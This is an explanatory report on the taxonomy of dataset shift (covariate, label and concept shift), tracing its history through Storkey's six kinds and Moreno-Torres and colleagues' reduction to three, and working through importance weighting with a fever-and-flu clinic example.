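# Covariate, label and concept shift: the standard taxonomy of dataset shift and its limits for temporal data

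## A prediction task as a joint distribution that can change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learned from and the data it is used on. A model that predicts a label from inputs, such as a diagnosis from symptoms, relies on regularities in past examples, so its predictions can go wrong when those regularities no longer hold. The standard taxonomy classifies shifts by what changes. In covariate shift the distribution of inputs changes, in label shift the distribution of classes changes, and in concept shift the relation between inputs and label changes. Researchers use the taxonomy to work out which problems they can fix without collecting new labels. It fits data gathered over many years less well, because hospitals, for example, replace their instruments and redefine diagnoses while the model stays the same.

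Hospitals also provide some of the best-documented failures. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems that raised an alert when a patient seemed at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital switched the alerts off because too many were spurious. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the COVID-19 pandemic, which brought in different patients and changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's. Daily alerts were 43% higher three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case than three weeks before it (1,363 against 953), although the number of inpatients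 had fallen by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. They also point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a model can raise more alerts about sicker patients without becoming less accurate. So even in this much-cited case, it is unclear how much of the problem came from a new mix of patients and how much from fever becoming a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

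Slower change also does damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports that a sepsis model built on intensive-care admissions from 2008–2010 performed worse on patients admitted in 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its performance on 2008–2010 patients. Few developers seem to plan for such change. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

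### Inputs, labels and their joint distribution

A prediction task has inputs x and labels y. Inputs are also called features or covariates, hence the term "covariate shift". The feature space is the set of values x can take, and the label space is the set of values y can take. Real feature spaces are often very large (every possible chest X-ray, for instance), but a feature space with two values is enough to show how the definitions work.

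An imaginary clinic records only whether each patient has a fever (x = 1) or not (x = 0), and wants to predict whether they have flu (y = 1) or not (y = 0). Thirty per cent of patients have a fever, and 80% of those have flu. Of the patients without a fever, 10% have flu. Multiplication gives the share of all patients in each of the four groups: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for fever with flu, 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 for fever without flu, 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 for flu without fever, and 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 for neither.

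| | Flu (y = 1) | No flu (y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fever (x = 1)** | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| **No fever (x = 0)** | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| **Total** | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The four inner numbers are the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each combination of input and label. Every other probability in the example follows from them. The totals in the table's margins are the marginal distributions P(x) and P(y), and the prevalence of flu, in the bottom row, is 31%. A conditional distribution describes one variable among the cases that share a value of the other. P(y|x) is the distribution of labels among patients with a given input, so P(flu|fever) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with a given label, so P(fever|flu) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.774 and P(fever|no flu) = 0.06 / 0.69 = 0.087.

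Two products therefore yield the same joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The 0.24 in the table, for example, is 0.80 × 0.30 and also 0.774 × 0.31. Dividing both products by P(x) gives Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), which converts one conditional into the other.

The two factorisations are mathematically equivalent. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) choose between them according to the causal direction of the problem. They write P(y|x)P(x) where the inputs cause the label, and P(x|y)P(y) where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. The clinic example is of the second kind, because flu causes fever. But the doctor observes the fever and wants to know whether the patient has flu, so they need P(y|x), which runs against the causal order. This mismatch causes much of the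 difficulty of the subject, because by Bayes' rule P(y|x) depends on how common flu is, and so can change even if flu causes fever as often as before.

The support of a distribution is the set of values to which it gives non-zero probability (or, for continuous quantities, non-zero density). All four combinations occur in the clinic, so the support is the whole table. If the clinic had turned away everyone without a fever, x = 0 would still belong to the feature space but not to the support, and the records would contain no data on how often people without a fever have flu.

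### Risk, and the assumption of a single distribution

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input. To compare classifiers one needs a loss function, which sets the cost of predicting one label when the truth is another. The simplest, the 0/1 loss, charges 1 for a wrong prediction and nothing for a right one. The expected loss over the joint distribution is the classifier's risk:

R(h) = Σ P(x, y) ℓ(h(x), y)

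Here h is the rule, ℓ is the loss, and the sum runs over all combinations of x and y. With the 0/1 loss, the risk is the probability of a mistake.

A yes/no input and a yes/no label allow only four prediction rules. Predicting flu only in patients with a fever is wrong for feverish patients without flu and for flu patients without a fever, so its error is 0.06 + 0.07 = 13%. Never predicting flu has an error of 31%, always predicting it 69%, and predicting it only in patients without a fever 87%. Thirteen per cent is thus the lowest error possible in this clinic from fever alone. No amount of training would reduce it, because fever does not determine flu.

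In practice, nobody has the table. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats the joint distribution as a theoretical construct that we can reason about without knowing it, and warns that even defining a good population is often tricky. A developer has a sample of labelled cases, computes the average loss on that sample, known as the empirical risk, and chooses the rule that minimizes it.

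Generalizing from the sample to future patients relies on two assumptions: the training examples are independent draws from a fixed, unknown distribution, and new cases come from that same distribution. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), most supervised learning algorithms in practical use rely on these assumptions.

These assumptions buy a good deal. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give a standard guarantee for a developer who chooses among a finite number |H| of rules with n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the error on the sample by no more than

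√[ (ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

For the clinic's four rules, 1,000 patient records and δ = 0.05, that comes to about five percentage points. With 10,000 records, it falls to 1.6 points. But the "true error" in this guarantee is the error on the distribution that produced the records. If the clinic sees a different population next winter, the guarantee still holds for last winter's patients, but collecting another million of last winter's records would not extend it to the new ones.

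### Why the kind of change matters

The training distribution is the joint distribution of the data a model learned from, and the deployment distribution is that of the data it is used on. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define dataset shift as any difference between the two. This breadth suits a definition, but it does not help someone repair a model, because if the change can take any form, there is no basis for working out how to correct for it.

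*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. The pictures stay the same, but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. In the clinic example, suppose that 30% of patients still have a fever, but flu is now present in 20% of patients with a fever and 90% of those without. The error of "predict flu if fever" then rises from 13% to 87%.

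More training data or unlabelled deployment data would not help. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, supposes that the developer knows the training distribution and the deployment distribution of the inputs perfectly, but has no deployment labels. Many joint deployment distributions are consistent with that knowledge, and they differ even in how common each class is. Tasche calls the problem ill-posed until the developer restricts the range of deployment distributions under consideration.

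The usual restriction is to assume that some part of the joint distribution has stayed the same. Suppose the share of the clinic's patients with a fever rises from 30% to 40%, and no new diagnoses have come in yet. The estimate of how common flu is now depends on which part we assume has stayed the same.

- If P(y|x) has stayed the same, which is the covariate shift assumption, 80% of feverish patients and 10% of the others still have flu. Prevalence is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 38%.
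- If P(x|y) has stayed the same, which is the label shift assumption, flu still brings a fever in 77.4% of cases, and 8.7% of patients without flu still have one. The prevalence p has to satisfy 0.774p + 0.087(1 − p) = 0.40, which gives about 46%. A feverish patient's chance of having flu has then risen from 80% to 88%.
- If P(y|x) is free to change in any way, which concept shift allows, prevalence could be anything from zero to 100%.

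Each named kind of shift is an invariance assumption. It specifies which part of the joint distribution stays fixed, and that part makes old records informative about new patients. Even concept shift, in its strict form, assumes an invariance, since it holds P(x) constant in problems where inputs cause labels. But this helps little with prediction, because the new relation between inputs and labels could be anything.

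Tasche holds that data of this kind, with no deployment labels, cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. That is right for a fever rate of 40%, but not quite right for every rate. If 85% of patients had a fever, label shift alone could not explain it, because the rate would be only 77.4% even if every patient had flu. Except in such extreme cases, choosing between the two requires knowing how the change came about. If the extra fevers are due to a bad flu season, flu presumably still causes fever at its old rate, and 46% is the better estimate. If a neighbouring practice has started sending over its feverish patients, whatever the cause of the fever, 38% is the better estimate. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) describes these two assumptions as the prominent ones in the field, but argues that label shift may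 be too restrictive because it allows no change in P(x|y).

An invariance assumption can also be true without being useful. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place evenly spaced points along a line. The training distribution covers every second point, all labelled 0, and the deployment distribution covers the points in between, all labelled 1. No point ever changes its label, so the covariate shift assumption holds. The points are so finely interleaved that the two distributions assign nearly the same probability to any given interval. Yet the best cut-off rule for the training data is wrong on almost all of the deployment data. Because the supports do not overlap, a constant P(y|x) does not allow a learner to infer the labels of one set of points from the other. Ben-David and colleagues note that they could make the supports overlap by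 giving every missing point a very small probability, without changing the result. They conclude that covariate shift is a rather weak assumption and cannot guarantee success on its own.

### One feature space, one label space

The definitions above assume that the training and deployment distributions share the same feature space and the same label space. Otherwise, a change in P(x, y) has no clear meaning, because there is no common set of (x, y) pairs on which to compare the two distributions. Kouw and Loog make this condition explicit by defining a domain as an input space, an output space and a probability distribution, and domain adaptation as the problem in which both spaces stay fixed while the distribution changes.

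This assumption is harmless for the fever example, at least over one winter, but it is a strong one over a decade. Finlayson and colleagues mention hospitals that move to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes, under which the old definitions no longer match. They also mention more sensitive blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, which change how doctors should interpret a detectable level. In cases like these, the set of things the probabilities apply to has changed, and the probabilities may have changed too.

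## How the three-part taxonomy was put together

The term "concept drift" comes from research on programs that learn from a stream of examples, and "covariate shift" comes from statistics. A book published in 2009 grouped several kinds of change together as dataset shift, and in 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues reduced them to three. The resulting taxonomy is easy to remember, but it doesn't cover changes in measurement, such as the introduction of a more sensitive blood test.

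### Drifting concepts and changing populations

In machine learning, a concept is a rule that separates positive cases from negative ones, such as "small and red". Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond Incremental Processing*, studied learners that see examples one at a time while the rule itself may change, which they called drift. Such learners must also tolerate noise, or feedback that is sometimes wrong. Noise and drift are hard to tell apart because each first appears as a failed prediction. In the clinic from the fever example, one feverish patient in five does not have flu, so one such patient is weak evidence that the rule has changed. Three in a row would occur by chance 0.8% of the time, so they could be bad luck or a sign that the flu season has ended. Schlimmer and Granger's program, STAGGER, learned rules made of "and", "or" and "not", and could follow them as they changed.

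In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996), Widmer and Kubat traced drift to changes in a context that the learner may not observe. Their algorithms learned from a limited window of examples and stored old rules in case an earlier context came back. For example, a clinic could store a rule learned in one winter and reuse it the next.

Others asked how fast a concept can move before nobody can follow it. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, drew the inputs from one fixed distribution and let only the rule change. They measured the rate of drift as the probability that the rules before and after a step disagree about a random input. For classes of rules that are efficiently learnable in the first place, they proved that an efficient algorithm can keep its error rate at ε as long as the drift rate is at most a constant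 times

ε² / (d² ln(1/ε))

where d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how rich the class of rules is. Halving the error one is willing to accept therefore cuts the tolerable drift by more than a factor of four. This set-up is already concept shift in the strict sense, with P(x) fixed and P(y|x) moving.

In all this work the learner keeps receiving labels, so it can detect its errors and revise its rule. The later taxonomy compares two fixed distributions and is most useful when labels are missing at deployment.

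Statisticians used the term "population drift". According to Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva (2007), in *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments*, Kelly, Hand and Adams used it in 1999 for a change either in the class frequencies or in the probability of each class given the features. These changes seem to correspond to what are now called label shift and concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, however, list population drift as another name for covariate shift, which this definition does not mention. Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva tried to avoid the term "concept drift" because they thought it was so likely to confuse readers.

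### Covariate shift and the direction of cause

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in a 2000 paper for cases where the inputs have one density in the observed data and another in the data used to judge the predictions. To correct for the difference, Shimodaira weighted each observation by the ratio of the two densities. In a comment in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Shimodaira recalls coining the term to give the paper a title. When Shun-ichi Amari asked at a Tokyo workshop why it was called that, Shimodaira concluded that the name did not convey its context. Shimodaira also describes covariate shift as just a special form of selection bias, which statisticians had long known about, and admits moving on to other research partly for lack of a good application.

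Causal direction entered the taxonomy through a dispute about ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the share of positive cases that a classifier catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. In the clinic, the rule "predict flu if fever" catches 77.4% of flu patients and wrongly flags 8.7% of the others. Neither figure depends on how common flu is, as long as flu and other illnesses cause fever as often as before. In 2005 Fawcett and Flach replied to a paper by Webb and Ting on whether ROC analysis can predict a classifier's performance when class frequencies change. As Moreno-Torres and colleagues recount, Fawcett and Flach divided problems into those where the inputs determine the class (X→Y) and those where the class determines the inputs (Y→X). The assumption that each class keeps the same distribution of inputs is natural in a Y→X problem but much less so in an X→Y problem,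 where a change in class frequencies usually comes from a change in the inputs.

The causal direction is not always obvious. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit card fraud as a typical X→Y problem, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. But one could equally say that the theft of the card causes the unusual purchases, which would make it Y→X.

### Storkey's six kinds

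*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* grew out of a 2006 workshop called "Learning When Test and Training Inputs Have Different Distributions". Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues defined dataset shift broadly, as any difference between the training and test joint distributions, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues later adopted this definition. But the book kept the workshop's emphasis on inputs, and all five chapters in its part on algorithms are about covariate shift.

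In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey describes a broader set of six kinds of shift. He draws a causal diagram for each and shades the variable whose distribution may change. The six kinds therefore describe how the data arose, and one cannot always identify them from the probabilities before and after the shift.

In simple covariate shift, the inputs cause the label and only the distribution of inputs changes. Storkey's example is predicting lung cancer within five years from smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke, but it doesn't change the risk for someone who smokes as much as before. Storkey concludes that a correct model of P(y|x) needs no adjustment.

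Prior probability shift is the counterpart for problems where the label causes the inputs, and only the label frequencies change. For example, a spam filter may have learned how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and then be used on an inbox with far more spam. The word frequencies it learned for each class still hold, but the new share of spam has to replace the old one in Bayes' rule.

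Sample selection bias arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter the training data, in a way that depends on the label. If v = 1 marks the cases that get in, then

P_train(x, y) = P(v = 1 | x, y) P(x, y) / P(v = 1)

while the deployment distribution is simply P(x, y). A survey at a railway station, for example, reaches leisure travellers more easily than commuters in a hurry. Cleaning a dataset can have the same effect, since someone who throws away illegible handwritten characters will throw away more of the characters that people tend to write badly. Storkey stresses the dependence on the label. If selection depended on the inputs alone, P(y|x) would be the same among the selected cases, and the result would be simple covariate shift.

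Imbalanced data is a deliberate form of selection bias. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a developer keeps all of their records but only one in 99 of the rest. Half of the training cases then have the disease, which makes it easier for the model to learn what the disease looks like, but its predicted probabilities are far too high for real patients. A predicted 90% chance of disease, or odds of 9 to 1, has to be corrected to odds of 9 to 99, or about 8%. Storkey observes that practitioners often skip this correction and find that the classifier seems to work better without it. This is probably because missing a rare case is worse than raising a false alarm, and the inflated probabilities happen to reflect that.

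Domain shift is a change in measurement. The label depends on an underlying quantity, but the data contain only a transformed version of it, and the transformation changes. For example, inflation changes how much a recorded sum of money can buy.

Source component shift, which Storkey thinks may be the most common kind of all, occurs when the data come from several sources whose proportions change. The clinic's table could have arisen from such a mixture. Suppose half the patients come from a school, where 40% have a fever and 90% of those have flu. The other half come from a care home, where 20% have a fever and 60% of those have flu. In both places, 10% of the patients without a fever have flu. Put together, the two groups give exactly the table's 30% fever rate and 80% chance of flu given a fever. Now let the school's share fall from a half to a fifth, with no change inside either group:

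| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(fever) | 30% | 24% |
| P(flu) | 31% | 24.4% |
| P(flu\|fever) | 80% | 70% |
| P(fever\|flu) | 77.4% | 68.9% |

Someone who sees only the pooled records finds that all of these probabilities have changed. Storkey calls this version mixture component shift, because each record comes from a single unknown source. The other two versions are mixing component shift, in which each measurement is an average over the sources, and factor component shift, in which the influences on the data keep their form but change in strength.

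The six kinds overlap a good deal. Rebalancing a dataset is a form of selection bias, but for someone who models P(x|y) and P(y) it is also prior probability shift of a known size. Storkey shows how to rewrite selection bias as source component shift, by treating all cases with the same chance of selection as one source, though the result is not very natural. Storkey prefers to keep the two separate, because selection bias is a change in how people collect the data, while source component shift is a change in what causes the data.

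Storkey's list does not include a change in P(y|x), the relation between inputs and label, as a separate kind of shift. P(y|x) may change as a by-product of another kind, as it does when the school sends fewer patients. The book's index has an entry for "dataset drift", which refers the reader to dataset shift, but no entry for concept drift.

### The reduction to three

Moreno-Torres and colleagues factorised the joint distribution according to causal direction, as P(y|x)P(x) for X→Y problems and P(x|y)P(y) for Y→X problems, and let one factor change at a time.

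- Covariate shift occurs only in X→Y problems. P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same.
- Prior probability shift occurs only in Y→X problems. P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same.
- Concept shift means that the cause keeps its distribution while its relation to the effect changes. In X→Y problems P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same; in Y→X problems P(x|y) changes and P(y) stays the same.

"A unifying view on dataset shift in classification" (2012) added concept shift to the taxonomy, noting that the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* had not mentioned it. The paper also changed "drift" to "shift" to match the other names.

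They also reclassified sample selection bias as a cause of shift rather than a kind of shift. Its effect depends on how the sample is selected. Completely random selection causes no shift. Selection on the inputs alone can cause covariate shift, selection on the label alone can cause prior probability shift, and selection on both can cause any of the three kinds. For instance, a bank learns whether a customer defaults only if it approved the loan, so its training data lack the applicants it turned down. The other main cause they discuss is a non-stationary environment, one that differs across time or place. Research on concept drift started from change over time, but this taxonomy treats time as one possible reason why two distributions differ.

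| Kind in Storkey's chapter | What changes | Treatment by Moreno-Torres and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | Distribution of inputs | Kept, for X→Y problems only |
| Prior probability shift | Label frequencies | Kept, for Y→X problems only |
| Sample selection bias | Which cases enter the training data | Moved to the causes |
| Imbalanced data | The same, by design and by label | Covered by selection on the label |
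| Domain shift | How inputs are measured | Left out |
| Source component shift | Proportions of the sources | Left out |
| (none) | Relation between cause and effect | Added as concept shift |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote Storkey's chapter for several of their definitions but do not explain why they dropped domain shift and source component shift. A plausible reason is that both depend on something absent from the data. Domain shift depends on the true quantity behind a measurement, and source component shift depends on the source of a record. A scheme built from the factors of P(x, y) has no variable for either.

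Moreno-Torres and colleagues include, for completeness, the case where both factors change at once. They don't name it, and they say that researchers usually ignore it because it is rarer than the others and because "we currently consider them impossible to solve". The school and the care home belong here, since both factors change whichever way one writes the joint distribution. The kind of shift that Storkey suspects is the most common therefore falls into a category that Moreno-Torres and colleagues call rare, though neither side gives figures for how often such shifts occur.

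Restricting covariate shift to X→Y problems also excludes some cases in which P(Y|X) stays the same. When the neighbouring practice sends the clinic its feverish patients, P(flu|fever) does not change, so the doctor can keep using the old probabilities of flu given fever. But flu causes fever, which makes this a Y→X problem, so by definition it cannot be covariate shift. It is not prior probability shift either, because the share of flu patients with a fever has risen from 77% to 84%. Since prevalence has risen too, the case is one of the "impossible" ones. The restriction also conflicts with the paper's own account of selection, in which selection on the inputs can produce covariate shift, with no condition on the causal direction.

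### The same name for different changes

Much of the 2012 paper, which set out to settle the terminology, documents how inconsistent it had become. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen labels for dataset shift as a whole, among them "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points". They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Japkowicz (2008) require P(y|x) to stay the same, whereas Cieslak and Chawla (2009) say covariate shift occurs when P(y|x) changes. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Chawla, who had published these conflicting definitions, both co-authored the 2012 paper.

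It did not quite settle it. The paper's formal definition of prior probability shift holds P(x|y) fixed, but its closing summary holds P(y|x) fixed instead. This is presumably a slip, but it changes the meaning completely. P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over the inputs:

P(y) = Σ P(y|x) P(x)

If P(y|x) is fixed, P(y) can change only if P(x) changes. Any case that fits the summary's definition is therefore covariate shift in the ordinary sense, as in the clinic with the extra feverish patients. The summary also uses "dataset shift" only for differences that fit none of the three kinds, although the formal definition covers any difference.

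"Label shift", now the common name for prior probability shift, has also been used inconsistently. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, define it as a change in P(y|x), which most authors would call concept shift. One of their examples is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, where better treatment raised one-year survival from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013. Another is an artificial dataset in which y = x plus noise becomes y = −x plus noise. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, this second example counts as label shift under their definition even though the overall distribution of y does not change.

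Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, describe label shift as the label counterpart of covariate shift, in which P(y) changes and P(y|x) does not. The 2012 summary gives the same definition. Both describe a kind of covariate shift, because if P(y|x) is fixed, P(y) can change only if P(x) does.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines label shift in the usual way, as a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed, but illustrates it with a new class that appears after training. The definition is of little help in that case because the training data contain no examples of the new class, so nobody can use them to learn its P(x|y) or check that it has stayed the same.

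*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes for undergraduates, puts new classes under covariate shift instead. It defines label shift as a change in the distribution of labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same. By the same equation as before, this requires P(y|x) to change, which makes it strict concept shift. The example is a cough, which would cause little worry today but suggested COVID-19 during the pandemic. More people cough when a respiratory disease spreads, though, so the distribution of inputs also changes. The example therefore fits the ordinary definition of label shift better than the one in the notes.

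These differences matter in practice because each definition suggests a different correction. If a hospital reads about "label shift" in treatment outcomes and applies a standard label shift correction, it will adjust the class frequencies, even though the change is in the outcomes for patients with the same features.

From here on, this report defines the terms by probabilities alone, regardless of causal direction. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed. In label shift, also called prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays fixed. Concept shift is any change in P(y|x). Storkey's domain shift is called "change of measurement" here, because "domain" has a much wider meaning in domain adaptation. Under these definitions, the clinic with the extra feverish patients is a case of covariate shift, even though flu causes fever.

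## Covariate shift, when only the inputs change

Suppose the neighbouring practice sends the clinic so many feverish patients that the share with a fever rises from 30% to 60%, while P(flu|fever) stays at 80% and P(flu|no fever) at 10%. In symbols, this covariate shift means:

P_dep(x) ≠ P_train(x) and P_dep(y|x) = P_train(y|x)

The rule "predict flu if fever" is wrong for 20% of feverish patients and 10% of the rest. Its error rate is now 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 16%, up from 13%, because the clinic sees more feverish patients, for whom the rule is less reliable. The clinic can calculate the new error rate from its old records, before any new diagnosis comes in.

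### Importance weighting

The risk of a rule h in deployment is its expected loss over the new joint distribution:

R_dep(h) = Σ P_dep(y|x) P_dep(x) ℓ(h(x), y)

Under covariate shift we can replace P_dep(y|x) with P_train(y|x). Multiplying and dividing by P_train(x) then gives

R_dep(h) = Σ P_train(y|x) P_train(x) × [P_dep(x) / P_train(x)] × ℓ(h(x), y)

The product of the first two factors is the training distribution P_train(x, y), and the ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(x). The deployment risk therefore equals the training risk with each example weighted by w(x). In the clinic, the weight is 0.60 / 0.30 = 2 for patients with a fever and 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.571 for the others.

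| | Share of old records | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fever, flu** | 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 |
| **Fever, no flu** | 0.06 | 2 | 0.12 |
| **No fever, flu** | 0.07 | 0.571 | 0.04 |
| **No fever, no flu** | 0.63 | 0.571 | 0.36 |

The rule is wrong in the two middle rows, which add up to 0.12 + 0.04 = 16%, exactly the error in deployment.

Computing the weights requires new inputs but no new labels, so the clinic only has to count fevers. When there are many inputs, a common method is to train a second classifier to tell new cases from old ones. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. In a pool of 1,000 old and 1,000 new patients, 900 have a fever, and 600 of those are new. The odds that a feverish patient is new are 2 to 1, so the weight for feverish patients is 2.

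All this depends on P(y|x) staying fixed, which we can rarely confirm from the new inputs alone. If the extra fevers came from a bad flu season instead, the weighted records would still give an estimated error of 16%, but the true error would be 19%.

### Whether the model needs correcting

Weighting corrects the estimate of a model's error, but researchers disagree about whether it also leads to a better model. In the clinic, it doesn't change the best rule, which is "predict flu if fever". The best prediction for a feverish patient depends only on P(flu|fever), not on how many patients have a fever.

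Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the general argument for models that output probabilities. At any input x, the true P(y|x) has the lowest expected logarithmic loss. A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(y|x) at every input. That setting then has the lowest average loss, whatever the distribution of inputs.

When a model is misspecified, meaning it cannot reproduce P(y|x), covariate shift can change which version of the model is best. Suppose the clinic must treat either all its patients for flu or none of them. In the old records 31% of patients have flu, so treating nobody is wrong less often. After the shift 52% have flu, and treating everybody is slightly better. A clinic that chose the policy with the fewest errors on the old records would still treat nobody, unless it weighted those records to match the new patients.

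*Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) summarises the general result, which Shimodaira proved in 2000. As the data grow, a weighted fit converges on the parameters that are best for deployment even if the model is misspecified, and an unweighted fit generally does not. If the model is correct, both converge on the true parameters, but the weighted fit tends to be less stable on finite samples.

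Sugiyama and colleagues illustrate the misspecified case by fitting a straight line to a curve. The training inputs cluster around 1 and the deployment inputs around 2. A line fitted without weights follows the curve's downward slope near 1 and keeps falling, but the curve turns up again before 2.

Storkey accepts the mathematics but not the usual conclusion, holding that a correct model of P(y|x) needs no adjustment. In the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Storkey argues that where weighting helps, the modeller has in effect switched from describing the whole curve to describing only the stretch that matters in deployment. A set of short lines, each covering its own stretch, would fit both the training and deployment data without weights. Weighting saves the effort of fitting lines that nobody will use, so Storkey regards its benefit as computational.

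Storkey's example of a model that needs no weights is the Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution over whole functions. Adding an input without its label doesn't change the model's predictions elsewhere. Down-weighting a labelled example would only make the model less certain.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how often anyone has a correct model. In the same book's closing comments, Shimodaira says that models in molecular evolution are always considerably misspecified relative to the amount of data, and that it is hard to find one that fits well with a modest number of parameters. Arthur Gretton reports that with plenty of data and careful tuning, weighting made little difference and did not always help, but that the gains were larger when researchers deliberately chose a simple model, for instance because they wanted to interpret it.

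Sugiyama's comment seems to me the best reply to Storkey. Very flexible models vary a lot from one sample to the next, so a developer has to choose how much flexibility to allow by comparing candidate models, some of them misspecified, on their error in deployment. The usual method, cross-validation, repeatedly holds out part of the training data and tests the model on it, so it estimates error on the training distribution rather than in deployment.

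Sugiyama and colleagues weight the held-out errors as well. In the straight-line experiment, they used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the fit. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. The best choice in hindsight would have given 0.069. The weights are therefore needed when choosing between models, even for someone who hopes to find a correct one.

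### Overlap and the cost of large weights

Importance weighting requires overlap, meaning that any input that can occur in deployment must have non-zero probability in training. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state this condition for continuous inputs as absolute continuity. The reverse is not necessary, because training inputs that never occur in deployment get a weight of zero.

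Suppose the clinic had turned away everyone without a fever while collecting its records, and 60% of its patients now have a fever. The weight for fever is 0.60 / 1 = 0.6, so the weighted error is 0.6 × 0.20 = 12%. This estimate leaves out the 40% of patients without a fever. The rule predicts that none of them has flu, and the records contain no evidence about whether that is right, so the true error could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. A change of units can also eliminate the overlap between old and new inputs, if the new readings fall where there were no old ones.

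A little overlap is not much better than none. Suppose one in 10,000 of the old patients had no fever. Each such patient then has a weight of 0.40 / 0.0001 = 4,000. In 99 out of 100 samples of 1,000 records, no patient had flu without a fever, and the estimated error is about 12%. The remaining sample usually has one such patient, who counts 4,000 times, and the estimated error exceeds 400%. The average over all possible samples is exactly 16%, as derived, but no clinic's estimate would be close to that.

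This is also why the impossibility result of Ben-David and colleagues, which uses interleaved points, still holds when the supports overlap. Giving the deployment points a tiny probability in training formally satisfies the overlap condition, but a training sample of realistic size would still contain hardly any of them.

Shai Ben-David, in a comment in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts the possible relations between inputs and labels. In a large feature space, the training and deployment samples will probably share no points, so some single labelling rule can fit whatever labels the two samples have. The assumption becomes informative once we add, for example, that a linear function approximates the labels well, because the labels at some points then limit the possible labels at others.

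Even moderate weights reduce the effective sample size. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted examples are worth about n / E[w²] unweighted ones, where E[w²] is the average squared weight in the training data. For the clinic's shift from 30% to 60%, that average is 0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 0.327 = 1.43, so 1,000 records are worth about 700. In the straight-line experiment of Sugiyama and colleagues, the weights go up to 29 and the average squared weight is about 15, so their 150 training points are worth about ten.

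One remedy is to replace w(x) with w(x)^λ, where λ lies between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). Smaller values of λ pull the weights towards 1, which makes the fit more stable but corrects less of the shift. Zhang and colleagues average fits with different values of λ instead of choosing one. They prove that if their linear model is correct, unweighted least squares has the lowest expected error of all these combinations. If the model is misspecified, the error of their average approaches that of the best combination as the data grow.

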